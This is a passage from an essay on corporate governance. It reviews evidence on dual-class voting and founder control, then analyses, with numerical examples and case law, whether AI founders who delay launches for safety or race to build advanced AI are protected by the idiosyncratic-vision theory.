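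Share prices followed a similar pattern when companies announced that they would adopt unequal voting rights. They rose by 2.9% on average at companies that had been public for twelve years or less. The reaction at older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative.

After companies adopted unequal voting rights, later patents cited their patents more often, and the increase lasted. The 2019 version found that dual-class companies became less innovative with age, so the conclusion about innovation depends heavily on which companies a researcher compares.

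Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to founders' effort rather than their vision. In their model, a founder works harder when she knows that shareholders cannot later dismiss her and end her private benefits. The effects on *Q* were concentrated in industries with specialised equipment and workers, where a founder's effort is probably harder to transfer to another company. This explanation supports insulation for young companies, but it relies on the private benefits that Goshen and Hamdani wanted to set aside.

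Another result could support either explanation. Among companies with weak sales growth, investment responded less to *Q* at mature dual-class companies than at mature single-class ones. Kim and colleagues treat this as a sign that entrenched founders are reluctant to shrink what they have built. But a founder who still believed in her strategy after investors had lost faith would also keep investing.

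They also found that giving up unequal votes had no discernible effect on *Q* at companies with sunsets. They suggest that a sunset weakens a founder's incentives from the beginning, but a simpler explanation is that investors in these companies already expected the change.

The design also has weaknesses. Companies chose whether and when to change shareholders' voting rights, and the sample includes only those that survived at least two years afterwards. To reduce the first problem, Kim and colleagues used a period in the 1980s when the New York Stock Exchange banned unequal votes but other US exchanges allowed them. They found a similar rise in *Q*, but from only 22 companies that adopted unequal votes.

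In Belgium, dual-class companies made up half the value of the stock exchange in 1930, and parliament abolished the structure in 1934. According to Adams and Ferreira, a 2025 study by Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof found that share prices rose in response at companies that had adopted unequal votes later in life and fell slightly at those that had had them from the start. This resembles the US pattern, although all the companies were reacting to the same news, so other events that moved the whole market could have distorted the result.

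### Family control and returns

The person in control may matter more than the number of votes per share. In *Dual Class Shares*, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied companies from 2001 to 2017 in the Russell 3000, an index that covers almost the whole US stock market. A founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of the dual-class companies, so simply comparing them with single-class companies would largely mean comparing family firms with non-family firms.

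According to Adams and Ferreira, investors in the low-vote shares of dual-class family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more per year than investors in single-class companies without family control. Investors in single-class family companies had a smaller advantage, and investors in dual-class companies without a controlling family had none.

Anderson and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will take value from other shareholders. Investors who fear this pay less for the shares and earn more if the family behaves well. But Goshen and Hamdani's theory would also predict high returns if founders and their families were often right when investors doubted them. The data cannot separate these explanations, and families do not acquire control at random.

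Selling shares may also make a controller more willing to take risks, an advantage that Bebchuk and Kastiel acknowledged. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) examined 142 US companies that adopted unequal voting rights between 1978 and 1998. Companies whose insiders then sold at least 2% of the equity increased their profitability and investment relative to their industry, and sold businesses outside their main line of work. About half of the 142 companies had accepted a takeover by 2004, the same rate as similar single-class companies. Adams and Ferreira caution that these results are descriptive and note that comparisons of *Q* showed no significant difference.

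### Whether unequal votes keep founders in office

In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (2025), Aran, Broughman and Pollman tested the common assumption that nobody can remove a founder who holds extra votes. They matched each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with two similar single-class companies, and recorded when and why chief executives left up to July 2025. Adams and Ferreira examined a broader sample of 466 chief executives at dual-class companies and 2,046 at single-class companies, all of which listed between 2000 and 2025.

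| | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Aran and colleagues: median years from listing to departure | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Left because the company was sold or delisted | 16% | 32% |
| Resigned or replaced while the company continued | 38% | 39% |
| Adams and Ferreira: expected years in office during the first ten, all chief executives | 6.24 | 6.53 |
| Same, founders only | 7.25 | 7.12 |

Chief executives of dual-class companies kept their jobs longer in Aran and colleagues' sample, mainly because fewer of these companies were acquired. Founders may have used their votes to refuse offers, or founders who hoped to sell may have been less interested in unequal voting rights from the start.

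Aran and colleagues also estimated that 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones would not have happened if the company had performed well. This suggests that founders lose their jobs because of poor performance under either structure. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −46 to +56 percentage points, so there could be a large difference in either direction.

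Only 11 of the 79 dual-class chief executives held a majority of the votes just after listing, so few were controllers in the sense Goshen and Hamdani's theory requires. The average chief executive held 25.6%, while venture-capital investors together held 37%. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, two founders together held about 48% of the votes when it listed in 2019, and one of them stepped down as chief executive four years later. These results are therefore weak evidence about founders whom nobody can outvote.

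Share prices tended to rise when a dual-class company announced a new chief executive, and to fall or barely move when a single-class company did. Aran and colleagues suggest that unequal voting rights make it harder to replace a chief executive, so it happens mainly when the expected gain is large. If so, some founders stay longer than other shareholders would like, even if the two kinds of company appear to replace chief executives at similar rates overall.

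Adams and Ferreira's larger sample gives a more precise estimate for founders. Dual-class founders are expected to stay in office about seven weeks longer than single-class founders, with a 95% confidence interval from six months less to nine months more. Founders of either kind of company outlast other chief executives by about a year. The gap between dual-class and single-class founders is wider among companies that listed by 2015. Counting those still in office, dual-class founders of these companies had served an average of 8.3 years, compared with 6.1 years for single-class founders. This comparison includes only 61 dual-class founders, and Adams and Ferreira warn that the cut-off date is arbitrary.

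A founder can also step down as chief executive and keep control. Cremers and colleagues found that 88% of founder-managers of dual-class companies remained in some leadership position, including a board seat, eight years after listing or until the company left the sample, compared with 76% of those of single-class companies. A founder who becomes chair and keeps most of the votes can still prevent the company from abandoning her strategy, so studies of who is chief executive measure only part of her insulation.

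### Why founders get these terms

If unequal voting rights protect valuable strategies, they should be most common where founders are active and outsiders find the business hard to assess. Adams and Ferreira's data fit this prediction. Among technology companies, a founder was chief executive at listing in 61% of dual-class companies and 43% of single-class ones. In other industries, the figures were much closer, at 41% and 37%.

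But technology founders may just have had more bargaining power. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues examined nearly 6,000 US listings from 1994 to 2019. Founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of listings before 2007 to 19% in 2017–2019, while dual-class companies with other kinds of controllers did not become more common. Plentiful private capital predicted more founder control but not more control by parent companies or private-equity funds. Founder-controlled companies were also less likely to accept sunset clauses.

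Adams and Ferreira ask why founders would use their bargaining power to obtain control instead of a higher price for their shares. Founders could prefer control because they have a vision for the company or because they enjoy the private benefits of control, so evidence that they bargained successfully for it does not show why they wanted it.

Field and Lowry argue that private benefits are the main reason for unequal votes, based partly on an index of agency problems. A company gets one point for each of four features: a founder as chief executive or chair, a long-serving chief executive, the same person in both jobs, and an industry that makes little use of incentive pay. The growth in unequal votes occurred mainly among companies with high scores. But Field and Lowry count a founder's presence as a sign of agency problems, whereas Goshen and Hamdani would count it as a possible reason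 for insulation. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Goshen and Hamdani's theory than it first appears.

In Field and Lowry's data, only about a third of the dual-class companies that listed between 1988 and 2017 were founder firms. In about 22%, a parent company held the high-vote shares of a business it had partly sold. Within five years, 30% of these former subsidiaries had switched to equal votes, compared with 6% of similar dual-class companies without a parent. An average across all dual-class companies can therefore be misleading about founder firms.

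Venture capitalists backed 21% of the dual-class companies that listed from 1988 to 2014, compared with 43% of single-class ones, but the gap had nearly closed by 2015–2017. In Adams and Ferreira's data for 2013–2025, technology companies with venture backing were slightly more likely than others to list with unequal votes. Venture capitalists might be expected to resist terms that harm investors, but they may have lost bargaining power or decided that some founders were worth protecting.

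### What the comparisons leave out

Founders do not receive control at random. Researchers can match companies on size, industry and profits, but not on a founder's talent, her determination to keep control or investors' private impressions of her. Investors who admire a founder may both accept unequal votes and value her company highly, even if the unequal votes add nothing to its value. Comparing a company before and after a change in founder control helps only if nothing else that affects its value changed at the same time.

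The data may also leave out failed visions. Sonnenfeld and Tian defend unequal voting rights by pointing to the success of Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and Google's founders at Alphabet, but these examples, like Ford and Jobs, are poor evidence because they were selected for their success. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they usually begin when a company lists and so miss companies that failed before then.

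Suppose ten start-ups give their founders secure control. Four fail before listing and become worthless, and the other six list at $150 million each. Another ten start-ups let investors replace the founder, and each lists at $110 million. A researcher who studied only listed companies would conclude that founder control raised value from $110 million to $150 million. When the failures are included, the founder-controlled companies are worth an average of $90 million, which is less than the $110 million average for the other group.

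Companies continue to disappear after listing. In Cremers and colleagues' matched sample, about 44% of companies with a founder-manager at listing survived for eight years, compared with 34% of the others. Some failed and others were bought at a good price, so their absence from the data could make founder control look either better or worse than it was.

These studies measure company value, shareholder returns, executive tenure and pay, patents and investment. None of them measures harm to outsiders. Suppose an insulated founder adopts a manufacturing process that adds $100 million to her company's value and causes $300 million of damage to people who cannot recover their losses. Her company's *Q* would rise, and her control would look beneficial. If she refused, the company would be worth $100 million less, and by the same measure her refusal would look like a cost of her control.

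## Whether a belief about catastrophic risk is a vision

A founder who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may want to delay a product that her investors want to sell. Goshen and Hamdani's theory can support her control if she expects the delay to make shareholders richer, because she can then have an idiosyncratic vision. She does not have one if she expects the delay to make them poorer but would delay anyway to protect other people.

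### Launching or waiting

Suppose an AI company has a powerful new system ready to sell. If it launches now, shareholders will earn $100 billion, unless the system causes a catastrophe that leaves the company worthless. If it spends another year on safety work, rivals will take some of its customers, but shareholders will certainly earn $80 billion. If *p* is the probability that launching now causes a catastrophe, launching is worth 100(1 − *p*) billion dollars on average, so waiting is better for shareholders only if *p* exceeds 20%.

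Investors who put *p* at 2% think launching is worth $98 billion, so they expect waiting to cost the company $18 billion. A founder who puts *p* at 30% thinks launching is worth only $70 billion, so she expects waiting to add $10 billion to the company's value. If she owns 20% of the shares, she expects $2 billion of that gain to go to her and $8 billion to the other shareholders.

Another founder puts *p* at 10%. She thinks launching is worth $90 billion and knows waiting would cost shareholders $10 billion on average. She also owns 20% of the company, so if she waits to protect people outside it, she pays $2 billion of that and the other shareholders pay $8 billion.

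The 20% threshold applies only if the catastrophe would happen before the company earned anything. If shareholders had already received $60 billion by then, launching would be worth 100 − 40*p*, and waiting would be better only if *p* exceeded 50%. Founders therefore have a weaker financial reason to wait if they fear a distant catastrophe than if they fear an imminent one.

Waiting may not be safe either, because a rival could cause the catastrophe. Suppose there is a separate 25% chance that a rival's system makes both companies worthless, whatever the founder does. For the founder who puts *p* at 30%, waiting is then worth $60 billion and launching $52.5 billion. The threshold is still 20%, but she now expects to gain only $7.5 billion by waiting.

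Damage to outsiders does not affect the threshold. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage to other people would cost them the same $100 billion as one that only bankrupted the company.

### Four reasons for caution

Refusing to sell a product can be a business strategy, and Henry Ford's quarrel with his first investors was also about a delay. Since a vision need only be sincere, a founder's estimate that the probability of catastrophe is 30% can qualify as one even if every expert puts it at 1%. Such estimates are also harder for outsiders to verify than most business ideas, because investors can read safety test results but no test measures the probability of catastrophe.

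The condition of above-market returns is harder to meet. Suppose the resources tied up in the company could earn $75 billion elsewhere. The founder at 30% would then expect waiting, but not launching, to beat the market. If the resources could earn $85 billion, she would expect neither plan to beat the market, and closing the company would be best for shareholders. A founder who wanted to close it for this reason would not meet the definition, because she would expect only the ordinary return available elsewhere. She would also want to stop while investors wanted to continue, which is the reverse of the usual dispute.

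The condition that shareholders split the gains in proportion to their holdings matters most for cautious founders. The table (in billions of dollars) applies the definition to four founders who all want to wait.

| Why the founder would wait | Value of launching, by her estimate | Value of launching, by investors' estimate | Her expected gain or loss to shareholders from waiting | Idiosyncratic vision? |
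|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching would bring lawsuits and drive away customers | 70 | 94 | +10 | Yes |
| A catastrophe would destroy the company | 70 | 98 | +10 | Yes |
| A catastrophe would harm outsiders | 90 | 98 | −10 | No |
| A catastrophe would destroy the company, and investors agree | 70 | 70 | +10 | No |

The founder who fears lawsuits is thinking of an accident that the company would survive. She thinks it would cost $60 billion in damages and lost business, and puts its probability at 50%, while investors put it at 10%. Her belief concerns customers and courts, so it is an ordinary commercial judgment that happens to be about safety.

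The founder who wants to protect outsiders also disagrees with her investors about the risk, which she puts at 10% and they put at 2%. Launching would earn shareholders more at either figure, so their disagreement doesn't change what is best for shareholders.

If investors share the founder's estimate of 30%, every shareholder who cares about returns will vote to wait, so she doesn't need control to get her way. She is like a manager whose talent everyone values equally. She and the investors could still disagree about which safety work would help or whether she should direct it, and she could have a vision about either.

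They may also stop agreeing about the risk. Suppose a rival launches a similar system and nothing goes wrong. The investors might cut their estimate to 5%, while the founder concludes that the rival was lucky and lowers hers only to 25%. Launching would then be worth $95 billion to them and $75 billion to her. A cautious founder therefore has to worry that investors will become too confident after a success, in addition to the typical founder's worry in Goshen and Hamdani's account that they will lose confidence after a setback.

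### What Anthropic's founders have told investors

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. When the company prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. A founder who believes these risks are real therefore has a commercial reason to slow down.

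The prospectus also warned that a serious accident involving any advanced AI, including a competitor's, could turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. This risk makes caution less profitable for a single company. If Anthropic delayed its own product, it would bear the full cost of the delay and still be exposed to an accident at another company.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That range includes the 20% threshold in the example, but it covers the risk from AI as a whole, whereas *p* is the risk added by one company's decision to launch one system. Someone could put the overall risk at 25% and still think that his own company's next product added almost nothing to it.

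Amodei made a more specific prediction in September 2026, when, according to Ortutay, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. A danger this close would affect the value of a company's shares much more than one several decades away.

According to Nolan, the prospectus also warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This limits the argument that caution is profitable because it avoids liability. A court can order a company to pay for all the damage it causes, but victims can collect only what the company and its insurers have. Any loss above that amount falls on outsiders and gives shareholders no further financial reason to be careful.

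Such warnings might persuade investors to adopt the founders' view of the risk, which would leave less disagreement for control to settle. But Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, investors who rely on the prospectus may still rate the risk lower than the founders do.

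Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. But investors can learn more from it about the financial reasons for caution than about how much money the founders would give up to protect outsiders. In a letter in the filing, the founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", which suggests that they care about more than returns.

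### Facts and whose losses count

Goshen and Hamdani assume that a founder and her investors "share the objective of maximizing the firm's expected return" and disagree only about how to do it. Their theory therefore covers disagreements about facts, such as the size of *p*, but not disagreements about whose losses should count.

Let *H* be the damage, in billions of dollars, that a catastrophe would do to outsiders, and let *w* be the weight the founder gives to a dollar of outsiders' losses compared with a dollar of shareholders' losses. She will wait if 80 exceeds 100(1 − *p*) − *wpH*, that is, if *p* exceeds 20/(100 + *wH*). If she ignores outsiders, *w* is zero and the threshold is 20%. If the damage would be $300 billion and she counts all of it, the threshold falls to 5%. A founder who puts *p* at 10% may therefore wait even though she knows that shareholders will lose by it.

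If new tests convinced the founder who puts *p* at 30% that it was really 2%, she would agree with her investors and launch. But no test can establish what *w* should be. Aumann's theorem does not settle *w* either, because it concerns probabilities, and two people who agree about every probability can still care about different people.

One way to tell the two kinds of founder apart is to ask what each would do if a catastrophe would ruin the company but hurt nobody else. The founder at 30% would still wait, because shareholders would still gain from waiting, while the founder at 10% would launch. This test relies on honest answers, and nobody could check whether the founders had given them.

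Protecting outsiders is not a private benefit in the usual sense either. The founder may take pride in it, but most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares. The difference hardly matters to the other shareholders, who in either case pay for something they don't receive.

### Founders with both reasons

Most cautious founders probably care about both returns and outsiders. Suppose a founder puts *p* at 15%, so she thinks launching is worth $85 billion and waiting would cost shareholders $5 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do $300 billion of damage to outsiders. She will wait if she counts each dollar of outsiders' losses as more than about 11 cents of shareholders' losses.

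Her investors, who put *p* at 2%, think that waiting costs $18 billion. She thinks it costs $5 billion, and she accepts that loss for the sake of outsiders. Strictly, she has no idiosyncratic vision, because she expects her plan to lower returns. Yet most of her dispute with investors, the $13 billion gap between their estimates, is the kind of factual disagreement that Goshen and Hamdani want to protect, and the law cannot give her control over only that part of the decision.

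Investors cannot infer her reasons from her conduct. A founder who puts *p* at 21% and ignores outsiders' losses will wait, and so will one who puts it at 10% and gives outsiders' losses a little more than a third of the weight of shareholders' losses. A founder's large stake in the company suggests that she is serious, but it doesn't show which of these reasons she has.

A founder's values may also influence her estimate of the risk. One who cares about outsiders may pay more attention to signs of danger and sincerely arrive at 30%, while one who is eager to launch may just as sincerely arrive at 2%. The definition requires only that a belief be sincere, so concern for outsiders can qualify if it has changed what a founder believes, but not if she states it as her reason. This result is odd, and courts could hardly correct it, because they would have to determine why she holds the belief.

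### Whether anyone can check the estimate later

Most business disagreements eventually produce some evidence. Ford's investors could see how his cars sold. But if a cautious founder waits, shareholders receive $80 billion whether *p* was 30% or 2%, and nobody sees what would have happened if she had launched instead. Even if she was right, the $10 billion she saved them would not appear in the accounts or the share price.

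A launch provides only limited evidence about whose estimate is right. Suppose an observer initially considers the founder's 30% and the investors' 2% equally likely to be correct. After one launch without a catastrophe, the observer should still give the founder's estimate a 42% chance of being correct. After five safe launches with the same risk, that figure falls to 16%. But if each system is more capable than the last, the risk may be growing, and earlier launches provide less evidence about the next one. A catastrophe on the first launch would raise the figure to 94%, but that evidence would come too late to help the company.

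This difficulty strengthens the argument for insulating a sincere founder, because later events may not restore investors' faith in her. It also makes caution a convenient excuse. A founder who delayed a product through bad management could claim to be waiting for safety tests, and even a successful launch a year later would not show that she had lied.

A large stake in the company would make this excuse expensive for the founder. A founder who privately agrees with investors that *p* is 2% loses $3.6 billion by waiting if she owns 20% of the company, but only $360 million if she owns 2%. The link between control and investment therefore matters at least as much for cautious founders as for others.

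### The shareholders' own survival

Shareholders could lose their lives in a catastrophe, as well as their shares. Even in purely financial terms, most have far more at stake than their investment in one AI company.

Suppose an investor's shares in the AI company will be worth $1,000 after a successful launch or $800 if it waits, and she has another $99,000 in other companies. If a catastrophe would wipe out all of these investments, her expected wealth is 100,000(1 − *p*) dollars if the company launches and $99,800 if it waits. She should therefore want the company to wait if *p* exceeds 0.2%, compared with 20% if she considered only her shares in the company. At the investors' estimate of 2%, launching would reduce her expected wealth by $1,800, not counting the risk to her life.

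Investors at 2% who press for a launch therefore consider only what happens to this company's shares. Delaware law is similarly narrow. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed a lawsuit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who argued that most of the company's investors owned shares across the whole market, so its directors had a duty to consider its effects on the wider economy. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, while Mark Zuckerberg had a large part of his wealth in Meta and would gain if it prospered at other companies' expense.

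Laster held that a company's directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, although its charter can provide otherwise. If those duties don't cover a shareholder's other investments, they presumably don't cover her survival either.

Protecting shareholders' other investments does not count as an idiosyncratic vision, because the gain would not come through the company and shareholders would not receive it in proportion to their holdings there. An investor with most of her savings elsewhere would gain far more than a founder whose fortune is all in the company. But if the catastrophe is large enough, most shareholders would be better off if the founder at 10% waited, so it is misleading to describe her as sacrificing them to outsiders.

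The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales would give these wider interests more weight. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports their argument that companies should serve everything their shareholders care about, not just raise the share price. They also argue that a shareholder with a tiny stake may sell to a buyer who will make the company do harm, because she doesn't feel responsible for the outcome. Investors who would prefer an AI company to wait might therefore sell their shares to a buyer who would launch.

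### Controllers in court

Courts have ruled against controllers who openly put other aims above shareholder returns, while leaving most of their business decisions alone. One example is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Henry Ford owned 58% of the company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. The company had paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915. In 1916, after it earned about $60 million in a year, Henry Ford decided to stop paying them for the time being.

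Henry Ford wanted to use the company's money to double the size of the factory and build a plant to smelt iron. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold every car it made at the old price. The court estimated that the lower price would reduce the year's income by at least $48 million.

Ford publicly explained this policy as a way to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The judges got the impression from his testimony that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. But in his written answer to the lawsuit, he maintained that lower prices were the better permanent policy for the company and that the expansion was in the shareholders' best interests.

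The Michigan Supreme Court held that directors may choose how to pursue profits for shareholders but may not replace that goal with another. It ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million, because it would still have had nearly $30 million in cash and bonds after paying for the whole expansion. But it let the expansion go ahead and did not make Ford raise his prices. The court wrote that "the judges are not business experts" and recognised that companies must often plan far ahead.

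Ford may have been less generous than he sounded. Roe (2021) notes that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new River Rouge factory, so Ford also had a business reason to hold back dividends. The court ordered the company to pay out cash that his plans did not require, but it allowed investments that he could plausibly describe as good for the company. A decision to delay a product for safety reasons looks more like those investments.

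The Delaware Courts dealt with a similar conflict in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster together owned more than 70% of craigslist, a website that published most classified advertisements free of charge. The auction company eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster took three steps against it:

- They changed the way craigslist elected directors so that eBay could no longer be sure of choosing one.
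- They adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which would have let other shareholders buy new shares almost for nothing if anyone bought 15% of the company. This stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block.
- They offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which reduced its stake to 24.9%.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. The judge admired their wish to serve communities but rejected the defence. He held that directors can promote other interests, but that doing so "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". The two men had not seriously tried to prove that their culture would raise profits. He also found that their real purpose was to punish eBay for competing, so the case was not purely a test of public-spirited management.

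The court cancelled the rights plan and the new shares but upheld the change to how directors were elected, as Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* explains. It did not order craigslist to charge more for advertisements. The judge said that Newmark and Buckmaster could preserve the site's culture as long as they held a majority.

The outcome depended partly on how closely the court examined each of the directors' actions. It required them to justify the rights plan as a reasonable response to a real threat, because directors can misuse such plans to keep themselves in power. The court reviews ordinary business decisions under the business-judgment rule and does not question a rational view that helping other people will eventually benefit shareholders. That rule would normally protect a founder who delays a product, but she would have less protection if she adopted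 a rights plan to keep the company cautious even after she sold her shares.

The law professor Jeffrey Gordon argues in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that no court will force a Delaware board to reduce harm to outsiders, but that the board may choose to do so, and that its position is especially secure if it says it has considered both the long term and the short term. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that the business-judgment rule largely protects directors who take other interests into account, even in an ordinary company. Anthropic has more explicit permission to consider those interests because it is a public benefit corporation.

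Gordon also thinks courts already let controllers pursue aims that other shareholders don't share, as long as they don't take an unequal share of the money. In *Mendel v. Carroll*, a controlling family offered to buy the rest of the company for $25.75 a share but would not sell at a rival's $27.80. The court refused to make the board dilute the family's stake. On Gordon's reading, the family valued the private benefits of control at more than the rival's price. A cautious founder could similarly refuse to sell to a buyer who planned to launch at once.

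The founder at 10% therefore has a good chance of winning in court even though she has no idiosyncratic vision. She can say that waiting will earn customers' trust and protect the company's long-term value, and the judge cannot measure *p*. Goshen and Hamdani's own legal rules would protect her too.

The founder must still be careful about what she says. Shareholders can try to overcome the business-judgment rule with evidence of bad faith. If she wrote in an email that waiting would cost shareholders $10 billion and that the money would be well spent, the email would help them. She would take less legal risk if she made the same decision but wrote only about trust and the long term.

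## Founders whose vision is to race

Some founders want control so that nobody can make them slow down. A founder may believe that the first company to build the most capable AI will earn extraordinary profits, and fear that her investors will become too cautious before her company builds it. Goshen and Hamdani's theory fits her more directly than it fits a founder who gives up profit for safety, because she expects to make every shareholder richer.

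### Why racing fits the definition

Goshen and Hamdani put no limits on what a founder's vision can be about, so a race to build superintelligence can qualify. They measure a founder's freedom against that of a founder rich enough to own the whole business. Nobody could force that founder to sell, close down or hire a professional manager, however much money she lost. Under their theory, a founder who needs outside money should get as much of this freedom as her investors have agreed to give her, regardless of whether the rest of the world would be better off without her product.

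A race also tends to produce the kind of dispute that Goshen and Hamdani describe. The company has to spend heavily for years before anyone knows who has won. If a rival releases a better model, the founder may see its test scores as a temporary setback, while investors see the same scores as proof that the company has lost.

A founder doesn't have an idiosyncratic vision if she mainly wants the fame of being first, or if her investors are as confident as she is. Both exceptions apply regardless of how dangerous the race is.

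### Musk's control of SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Adams and Ferreira report that SpaceX raised more than $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and they put Musk's cash-flow rights at about 42%. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX expected this to fall to 82.4% afterwards, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

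The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk has about 92% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders alone elect just over half of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman.

Musk's large stake meets Goshen and Hamdani's main condition for trusting a controller, but he does not have to keep it. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, so the class shrinks as he sells. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, according to the filing. If they kept them, Musk could still elect most of the board with slightly more than 477 million of his own, or about 3.6% of all the company's shares, though by then he would have lost his majority in ordinary shareholder votes. SpaceX warned investors that he might have less incentive to help the company succeed if he sold much of his stake.

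His Class B holding includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. At the offering price of $135, they would be worth about $176 billion. Success could therefore bring him more of the gains than his current stake would. Goshen and Hamdani do not object to extra pay that investors openly agree to, but this award gives him a reason to pursue its targets as well as the vision.

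They do rely on courts to review a controller's deals with herself, and SpaceX's shareholders will find it hard to get such a review. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws let shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3% of its shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI, so he had a conflict of interest like the one over SolarCity. The charter also lets him run businesses that compete with SpaceX.

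### What SpaceX is spending on AI

SpaceX told investors that the companies that best integrate their models and computing power are "best positioned to win the AI race". It planned to use part of the money from its listing to build more AI computing infrastructure. The table shows how much of its investment, in billions of dollars, already goes to AI. The AI business includes the social network X, and the 2025 figures include xAI, although SpaceX did not own it yet.

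| SpaceX's businesses | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit or loss, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Capital spending, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and spacecraft | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Satellite internet | 11.4 | +4.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| AI | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 | 7.7 |

AI accounted for 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026, though satellite internet was the company's only profitable business. SpaceX justified the spending by estimating that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI, but cautioned that the estimate might be wrong.

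Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group wrote a letter raising the question of testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in the value a company can recover from them. Such a test might show whether SpaceX had overvalued what it already owned, but it could not show whether Musk was right about the race.

SpaceX may also earn money from AI without winning the race. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, after a short period at a lower fee. That is about $15 billion a year, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI business. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. A founder with such customers can justify building data centres even to investors who think a rival will have the best model.

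### Zuckerberg's promise to Meta's investors

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. If his shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, he holds about 13% of the cash-flow rights. On that rough estimate, the wedge between his votes and his cash-flow rights is about 47 points, compared with about 40 at SpaceX, and he bears a much smaller part of any loss than Musk does.

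Meta's revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its capital spending nearly doubled from a year earlier. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that AI spending and legal settlements squeezed profit and free cash flow, the cash left after investment. Zuckerberg told investors he planned to make Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year. He also expected Muse to become highly profitable within several years, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

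This is close to a pure statement of an idiosyncratic vision. Zuckerberg asks shareholders to accept lower profits now for higher ones later, which they would share in proportion to their holdings. Investors can check the efficiency target after a year, but they must wait longer to learn whether the spending was worthwhile. Meta's existing business can pay for much of the investment, so Zuckerberg is less exposed than most founders to investors who supply money in stages and can refuse the next payment.

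### Musk's "robot army"

Musk gave a less clear-cut reason for wanting control of Tesla, where every share has one vote. Adams and Ferreira quote him as saying in 2025 that he would not feel "comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". He was referring to recommendations from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, and said the firms had "no freaking clue".

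Much of this matches the theory. Musk has a long project, fears that shareholders will remove him halfway through, and thinks that the people advising them don't understand it. But in this statement he doesn't claim that Tesla's shareholders would earn less from the robots if somebody else were in charge.

Musk's discomfort could have other causes. He may want to command the robots himself, which would be a private benefit, or he may worry about what a successor would do with them, which would be a concern for outsiders. His motive matters to Tesla's shareholders because enough money could compensate him for giving up control if he cared only about returns, but might not if he cared about who commanded the robots.

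Tesla's investors also never agreed to insulate Musk from removal. Goshen and Hamdani would hold investors to the bargain they made when they bought their shares, but Tesla's shareholders bought shares with equal votes, so Musk was asking for a new bargain. His statement might persuade them that he would rather build the robots elsewhere than risk removal. That would show that he has bargaining power, but it wouldn't show that his plan needs protection.

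### A race that loses $400 billion

Suppose entering a race costs a company $200 billion, and the winner gets a prize worth $1,000 billion. The founder puts the company's chance of winning at 30%, and the investors put it at 10%. Entering is good for shareholders if the true chance exceeds 20%. Both also accept that the company's entry creates a 5% chance of an accident that would do $10,000 billion of damage to outsiders, who could not recover their losses. The table gives the expected values in billions of dollars.

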